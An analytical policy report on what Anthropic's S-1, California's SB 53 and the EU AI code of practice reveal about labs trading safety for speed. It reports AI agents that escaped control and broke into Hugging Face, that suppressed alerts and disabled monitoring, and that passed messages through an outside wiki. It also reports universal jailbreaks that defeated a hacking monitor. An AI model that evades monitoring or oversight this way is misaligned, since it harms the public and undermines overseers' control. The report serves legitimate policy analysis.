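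Liability makes some parts of Anthropic's S-1 more reliable than a blog post. The filing says that Anthropic's models perform safety research and that a team examines them before release, and the company could be sued if either statement were false. A company's publicity staff face much weaker penalties for exaggerating. But the law encourages companies to overstate risks, so the S-1 is a better guide to what Anthropic does than to how dangerous its models are. Liability also does not turn the filing's warnings into commitments.

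The risk of being sued may even have made Anthropic less frank. It warned investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to tone such statements down. That might explain why Mowshowitz found the discussion of existential risk brief and written in the passive voice, but a wish to look like a normal company to investors would explain it equally well.

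Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish results every quarter and a full set of risk factors every year, starting with its annual report in early 2027. Lawyers usually start from the previous year's text, so changes such as replacing "could" with "has", or removing a sentence about withholding models, are likely to be deliberate.

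## California's SB 53: what developers must publish and what stays confidential

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses harm to the public, whereas Anthropic's S-1 is mainly about how AI could hurt its shareholders. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report certain dangerous incidents to the state. It does not require them to disclose what they spend on safety or how long they test a model.

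Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, explains that the state trusts AI companies to design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and public bodies have the power to check. The law aims to produce better evidence about AI's risks, not about companies' reasons for accepting them.

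### Who must comply, and about what

SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers.

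The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

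This definition excludes the harm in the chatbot suits. A lab could cut the time it spends testing how a model treats suicidal users, even to one day, and SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone.

### The duties

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to say on each topic, so it may choose its own thresholds and need not promise any minimum period of testing.

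Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

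- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

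If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a reasonable statement made in good faith.

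Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes, so one penalty would barely affect its decisions. An official finding that a lab had lied about safety would probably cost it more, through lost customers and shareholder suits.

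### Public, redacted, confidential or aggregated

| Item | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone | Public, with redactions allowed |
| Material change to the framework, with the reason for it | Anyone, within 30 days | Public, with redactions allowed |
| Transparency report | Anyone, by the day of release | Public, with redactions allowed |
| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, then aggregated from 2027 |
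| Warning of imminent danger | An appropriate authority | Not published |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential |
| Employee's report to the attorney general | Attorney general | Confidential, then aggregated from 2027 |
| Unredacted originals | Kept by the developer for five years | Confidential |

A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the originals, so an investigator could later check whether it had redacted an embarrassing test result as a trade secret.

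California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports, because the Legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption will keep a journalist from getting a report from the state, but it does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy in discovery, so some of these documents may come out through lawsuits.

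From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The law does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

These reports may contain very little, because only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered and officials may have to remove most of the detail to keep them anonymous. If a report lists four incidents, one careless lab could have had all of them, or four labs could each have had one through bad luck. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened or that every company read the definitions narrowly.

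### The facts needed to see a trade-off

To tell whether a lab gave up safety for money or speed, an outsider would need facts about resources, time and the people who objected. The table compares what SB 53 requires with what OpenAI published in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document OpenAI names as its framework under the law. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is the transparency report that accompanied a coding model released on 5 February.

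| Fact | Required by SB 53? | In the framework? | In the system card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | No | No | No |
| Safety budget | No | No | No |
| Computing power for safety | No | No | No |
| Planned testing time | No | No | No |
| Actual testing time | No | No | Partly: hours spent attacking one safeguard |
| Overruled objections | No | No | No |
| Commercial deadline | No, only the actual release date | No | No |
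| Risks found before release | Yes, in summary | Describes the method | Yes, in detail |

Under its framework, OpenAI tests a model against performance levels set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and OpenAI does not release the model if the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable, but it does not promise to publish that explanation.

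The system card contains much more, including material the law does not require. OpenAI's testers spent 3,526 hours in two campaigns attacking an automated monitor meant to block dangerous hacking requests. In one campaign, which took 1,375 hours, they found six complete universal jailbreaks, which got past the monitor on every example they tried. In the other, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks did not justify delaying the launch, given their nature and its other safeguards, and said it would fix them later.

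The card is good evidence that OpenAI accepted a risk, because OpenAI wrote that it knew of specific weaknesses and released the model anyway. It isn't evidence that OpenAI traded safety for money, because OpenAI didn't report how long a fix would have taken or whether anyone wanted to wait for one. OpenAI might have made the same choice without any competitors, since its other safeguards could still have caught the attackers.

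The 3,526 hours are also a poor guide to the quality of the testing. OpenAI's testers took about 229 hours for each universal jailbreak, while the UK's AI Security Institute built one in about ten. The two tests were not identical, but OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups succeeded faster. A few days with better attackers might therefore have added more than most of those hours did. The testers also worked with earlier models, between December 2025 and January 2026, so the figure doesn't measure how long OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

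### Comparing promises with conduct

SB 53 can still produce indirect evidence, because it makes a lab's published framework binding. If a lab promised two months of testing but released a model after one, the attorney general could penalise it without proving why it hurried. Outsiders would know that the lab had broken a safety rule, and could then look for a competitor's launch or a revenue target that might explain the early release.

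A company that can be penalised for breaking its promises has a reason to make vaguer ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it published before SB 53 became law, is more specific in places than its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of any model that reaches "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same level of ability in nearly the same words but does not explicitly require a halt. Fear of penalties might explain the difference, but it might also be because OpenAI designed the newer document to meet the minimum requirements of several laws and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further.

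Comparing versions of a framework can also show what a company has stopped promising. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, such as a model's ability to sway voters, from the risks it tracked under the *Preparedness Framework*. It argued that the danger did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that usage rules would deal with it better. Manipulation is back in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also has to satisfy the EU code. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. This means less work before a launch, but it could also be the right method, because influence campaigns are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

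Two passages of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* openly address speed and competition. OpenAI justified greater use of automated tests partly by citing its "faster cadence of model deployment". It also reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, its own safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's, and it announces the change. Such an announcement would be unusually direct evidence of a trade-off, because OpenAI would be admitting that a rival had led it to lower its standards.

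The same document makes it likely that records of overruled objections exist. OpenAI's leaders may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the company commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish these records, but a plaintiff's lawyer would know to ask for them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within weeks, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), so the company had a plausible commercial reason not to delay the release.

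The argument concerns one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. For large-scale internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which would protect OpenAI from a model that works against its developers. That line contains no exception, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, refers to such a model acting "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

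OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording of its safeguard requirement was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

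The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's has some merit because a safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it. Another table in the *Preparedness Framework* already lists a misalignment safeguards report as the potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and a High ability of any kind, so the line about hacking would add almost nothing if OpenAI were right. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI could make to show that a model is safe enough, so the company could have written the required report and made that argument in it.

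In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 edition, an outside commentator had interpreted the rule much as the Midas Project did, writing that High hacking ability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The post is useful evidence because it predates the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, though the word "probably" gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity a little support. Nathan Calvin of Encode told his followers that the text did not look ambiguous to him. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, so he had an interest in seeing the law enforced.

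OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for whether the model had long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its system card contains evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours of analysis, but the security firm Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the multi-stage attacks in one of its test suites.

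OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for the kind of safeguards report in dispute, because the monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and could not prevent harm. If the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's rules is correct, the company used and released the model without meeting its own standard, whereas on OpenAI's reading it accepted a weakness that the rules allowed.

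Neither outcome would establish that money was the reason, but it would help to know when OpenAI noticed the ambiguity. If staff spotted it months earlier, during a routine review, the explanation in the system card is innocent. If they noticed after learning that GPT-5.3-Codex would be rated High and that the monitoring wasn't ready, the explanation looks more like a way to keep the launch date.

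### Was the disputed rule legally binding?

The *Preparedness Framework* may not have been the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's legal framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not contain the disputed line. It is undated, so it is unclear whether it was in force in February 2026. Nolan reported that month that OpenAI's safety commitments were now binding under California law, but in July *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* a voluntary commitment.

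If it was voluntary, the attorney general probably could not penalise OpenAI for breaking it. He could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but OpenAI would answer that it had interpreted its own unclear wording in good faith.

No official action on the complaint has become public. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has prepared to enforce the state's AI laws and plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The formal investigation the office announced in September concerns the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

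Events in July made OpenAI's interpretation less useful to the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now?" The models included a newer one and an unreleased one, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. In August OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It will be worth checking how that version treats the disputed line.

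### Incidents outside the definition

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The attack killed nobody, exposed five customer datasets, and did far less than $1 billion of damage. It could have qualified under the law only as a case of a model deceiving its developer, but OpenAI could argue that it happened during a hacking test or did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

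Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. OpenAI may have changed its mind after the hack, or may have preferred to help write stricter rules that were coming anyway.

Bonta's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of the others.

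The unfair-competition law that Bonta invoked forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, but Xinhua mentions no claim based on SB 53. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, whereas the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

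A later discovery is closer to the law's definition. In early October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This seems to have happened in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke it. If OpenAI decided the behaviour was deceptive and materially raised catastrophic risk, it had to file an incident report, but the public could not see the report or learn that it existed.

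A lab may also learn from internal use that it tested too little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), a voluntary disclosure, reports that the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. Under SB 53 alone, such findings would appear only in a confidential summary, and only if OpenAI had included them in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

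### Employees who object

SB 53's whistleblower rules provide another way the authorities could learn of a rushed test. Developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and may make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem.

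If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a hard standard to meet, that it would have done the same thing anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in them. Directors will therefore find it harder to claim that nobody warned them. These quarterly reports could be valuable in a later lawsuit because they would record the objection, the date, and the company's response.

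SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, so it would not have protected the employees who told the Washington Post about GPT-4o's hurried testing. Believing that managers shortened a test to save money is also not enough for protection, because a shorter test is not a violation unless the developer's framework promised a longer one.

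### Should developers have to publish resource figures?

One argument against requiring labs to publish a breakdown of their computing power is commercial secrecy, because it could help a rival work out what a lab is building. In December 2025 xAI made a similar argument against a different California law, which requires companies to describe their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

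Companies could also game the figures. A lab that had to publish its safety headcount could relabel some of its engineers as safety staff, and one judged on testing hours could hire many unskilled testers. By that measure, OpenAI's 229 hours per jailbreak would look better than the British institute's ten. Safety work is also hard to define, because much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful to customers. If everyone misunderstood the figures, publishing them might be worse than publishing none.

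These objections are stronger for budgets than for dates. A lab could state when the final version of a model was ready, when each major test began and ended, and when the model went on sale. These dates are fairly easy to define and would reveal little to a competitor after the launch. A record of changes to the planned dates would be even more valuable. Companies could pad their schedules in advance, but they would find it hard to hide that a test had been cut from six weeks to one.

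Companies also have less reason to object on secrecy grounds when reporting is confidential. SB 53 already has a protected channel for internal-use summaries, and the state could collect safety headcounts and computing shares the same way, using one definition for every company. Officials could then ask why a lab's safety share had halved without publishing the amount. The EU's code of practice does address the resources that companies give to risk management. Nolan reported that Johnston described SB 53's floor as very low, since a company essentially has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Requiring companies to disclose testing dates would raise that floor with little extra work.

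### New York and Washington

Other governments could change how much of this information becomes public. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report every year. The shorter deadline informs officials sooner but doesn't make incident reports public. The new office could disclose more if it publishes its assessments of individual companies, not just totals.

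SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides, or preempts, it, so federal law could remove some of what California now requires. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into preempting state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). If federal law preempted SB 53, labs could still publish frameworks voluntarily, as they did before 2026, but California could no longer penalise them under SB 53 for ignoring those frameworks.

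SB 53 itself allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, and developers could then comply with that instead. The federal rules would not have to require that reports go to California, so the state's yearly totals could fall even if the number of incidents did not. In October 2026, according to Duball, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. The Office could designate this framework only if its reporting standards were strict enough.

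## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice covers the resources a lab gives to managing severe risks and the time its testers get, both of which SB 53 leaves out. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to provide enough of both and to tell a regulator what its testers received. It has to make very little of this information public.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

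The binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 53 requires these developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, but the experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that the extra duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Their statement opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's full copy of the chapter.

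The Act describes these duties in general terms. The code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one detailed way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance some other way. However, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its introduction (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). To fine a company, the Commission has to show that it breached the Act, so a signatory that ignores the code mainly loses its easiest defence.

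These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, more than a year before the duties applied, so it did not have to submit a report before the launch. The drafters recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years. In September 2026 the Commission's page still presented the July 2025 code and mentioned no amendment.

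### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, still including those four and Anthropic. The list includes neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of China's leading developers.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Meta still has to obey the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and said it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

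IAPP reported that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, answered industry's doubts by pointing out that AI companies had helped design the code, which was therefore "aligned with their needs". The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

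A signature is weak evidence that a company is willing to pay for safety, because signing also has commercial advantages. Signing may also have required little new work from some labs. Anthropic, for example, described the code's safety frameworks as building on its existing policy. Meta's refusal is equally weak evidence of carelessness, since a company could object to the legal uncertainty and still test its models well. xAI's choice is a little more revealing, since the company apparently found the copyright and transparency chapters harder to accept than the safety chapter, perhaps because companies set many of their own safety thresholds.

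### From the framework to the incident report

The safety chapter requires a series of documents, most of which go to the AI Office.

| Document | Contents most relevant to a trade-off | When the AI Office gets it | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible | Within five business days of internal approval | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
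| Framework assessment, at least yearly | Any breaches of the framework, and the reasons | Only if it asks | None required |
| Model Report | Why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, test results, and testers' resources | By release, though parts can follow up to 15 business days later | Summary, on the same condition |
| Model Report update | What changed and why | Within five business days of internal approval | Summary, on the same condition |
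| Serious-incident report | Harm, causes and response | First version within 2 to 15 days | None required |
| Retained records | Test methods and results, safeguards, key decisions | Only if it asks | None required |

In its framework, a company defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards each level requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, allowing a margin for error. The company sets these levels itself but must justify them to the AI Office.

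The assessment of the framework could be more useful than the framework itself. At least once a year, the company has to record in it "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". If managers skipped a promised test to meet a launch date, an honest assessment would include the test and the reason they skipped it. But a company that expects officials to read the assessment has a reason to describe the cause blandly, for example as a "scheduling issue".

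The Model Report must include a detailed case for accepting the model's risks, the conditions that would undermine that case, and a description of how the company decided to proceed. The company can redact it only where national security law requires. If the company timed its release because of a rival's launch, a full description would presumably include that. But a company could instead list the committees that met and the votes they took. The code does not require companies to disclose the original launch date or the objections that executives overruled.

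The AI Office does not approve models before release. If it considers a company to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report at launch and the rest up to three weeks later. The interim report must explain why the company considers release justified, but it can omit the full test results and the description of what resources testers had. Officials might therefore learn that testing was rushed only after the public had been using the model for weeks.

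A company must update the report when something seriously weakens its case for accepting the risks, such as an incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months even if nothing has gone wrong. Officials could compare versions to see whether a company's standards fell as competition increased.

The deadline for a **serious-incident report** runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

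These categories include events that SB 53 doesn't cover. A cyberattack by a model can require a report even if nobody dies and the damage is small. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could also require one if the company suspects that its model contributed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, so it might decide that it didn't have to report a similar death in Europe.

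Companies must keep records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Someone suing a lab in a US court could ask for the lab's own copies in discovery, as with the confidential records under SB 53.

### Adequate people, money and computing power

Measure 8.2 of the code requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies "oversee the allocation of resources" to the people responsible for systemic risks. These resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and include staff, money, information and computing power. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing those risks.

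The measure sets no minimum share of the budget. If it had applied to OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023, officials would have asked whether the team had enough for its job, not whether it received the 20% of computing power it was promised. Officials can look at particular people and tasks, so they do not have to decide what counts as safety spending. But this leaves much more room for argument than a fixed share would, because a company can always call its budget appropriate.

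An appendix on testing requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff, engineering support and computing power, including enough to repeat tests. They must also have time to design, run and analyse the tests, and "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". Another measure requires the Model Report to describe the resources that internal and external testers received. So for each new model, the AI Office should get much of the testing information that SB 53 doesn't require.

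Twenty business days is four weeks, whereas OpenAI reportedly spent one week testing GPT-4o. The figure is an example rather than a minimum. A team repeating familiar automated tests might need less time, and companies can reuse earlier assessments that are still valid. But a signatory that spent only a week on new and difficult tests would need to explain why that was enough.

An official could check compliance in four steps:

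1. Take the dates of the tests, the number of testers and the computing power from the Model Report.
2. Ask the company for the original test plan, the safety team's requests for resources, and the minutes of the meetings where managers considered them.
3. Compare what the team planned and requested with what it got, and check whether any shortage affected the results.
4. Test the model independently to see whether the company missed a dangerous ability.

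Suppose a safety team asked for 30 days and 2,000 chips and got ten days and 500 chips. The difference would not prove a breach, because teams often ask for more than they need. The case would be stronger if the testers had cancelled planned repeats, or if the model's scores were still rising when they ran out of time. If the minutes also gave the launch date as the reason for the cut, the official would have excellent evidence of a trade-off between the launch date and safety testing.

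An outsider can take only part of the last of these steps. The public summary of a Model Report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards, so a company can leave out the testers' resources. Even if the company publishes the number of testing hours, an outsider can't tell whether managers cut them without seeing the original plan.

There may also be too few officials to do all this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, which appears to be the same unit. A small team could still read every Model Report, but it could not investigate many companies' budgets or repeat many of their tests.

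### What the published frameworks contain

Early published frameworks do not always show how companies responded to the code. In a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks predate the final code, while Google DeepMind's and xAI's came out one to three months after it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the code. It sets out how OpenAI decides on a release. The company promises to record its reasons for accepting a risk but does not promise to publish them, which fits the code's division between a full Model Report and a public summary.

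The code requires a framework to describe who is responsible for systemic risks but not what resources they have, so OpenAI did not breach it by leaving out safety resources and testing times. Companies could easily include more than the code requires. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample framework based on the code with a separate section on resource allocation.

The code also requires signatories to log how and why they change their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows it, in some cases, to relax safeguards after a rival's launch. If OpenAI did this by rewriting the framework it gave to the AI Office, officials should receive an explanation. The public announcement that OpenAI has promised in such cases could be much shorter.

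### Why the files stay closed

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the safety chapter applies this rule to everything companies send the AI Office under the chapter. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, lets any EU citizen or resident request files from the Commission. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It would probably raise both objections if a journalist asked for a Model Report. EU courts have let the Commission presume that its competition files are confidential, and they might treat AI Act files the same way.

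Secrecy can help safety. A lab can explain exactly how its testers defeated a safeguard without teaching attackers to do it, and may be franker with officials than it would be in public. But the case for secrecy is much weaker for a testing schedule or a safety budget, which would be little use to an attacker. The AI Office could publish ranges, such as the shortest and longest testing periods in a year, though with so few companies readers might guess which company each figure came from.

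### Copyright and training data

According to BCLP, the copyright chapter commits signatories to a policy of using only works they can access lawfully, respecting website owners' refusals and handling complaints. Separately, the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including Meta, to publish a summary of its training content. These summaries can help rights-holders learn where a company got its data. They do not have to cover licence prices or executives' reasons for avoiding licences, which came out in the American copyright suits.

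### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission normally offers a company talks before issuing an order, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of these powers. The Commission can then make any promises from those talks binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

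A fine in 2027 would depend on a lab's sales in 2026. Anthropic's sales were about $33 billion in the first nine months alone, so its maximum fine would be well over $1 billion, more than 1,000 times SB 53's limit for one violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that a lab can be fined for refusing a request for information. It can also be fined for a false or incomplete answer. This gives the AI Office considerable leverage to get a lab's internal records, especially if it asks precise questions.

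The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, mostly ones not already in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen. One set of questions covered safety and the other covered copyright and transparency. The copyright and transparency questions were aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks or published no training-data summary, according to the Spanish site TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters of the safety chapter had recommended.

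By then, critics already doubted the system was working. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026). OpenAI had signed the code a year earlier. If Benifei was right, OpenAI either reported late or believed the reporting duty did not apply.

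A second incident shows how much confidentiality can hide. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not give the date. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The date would help show whether the company reported it "without undue delay", as the Act requires, and seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

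Regnier took a tougher line in public on 11 September, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards "entirely inadequate", according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The two companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the office judged insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) takes these details from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

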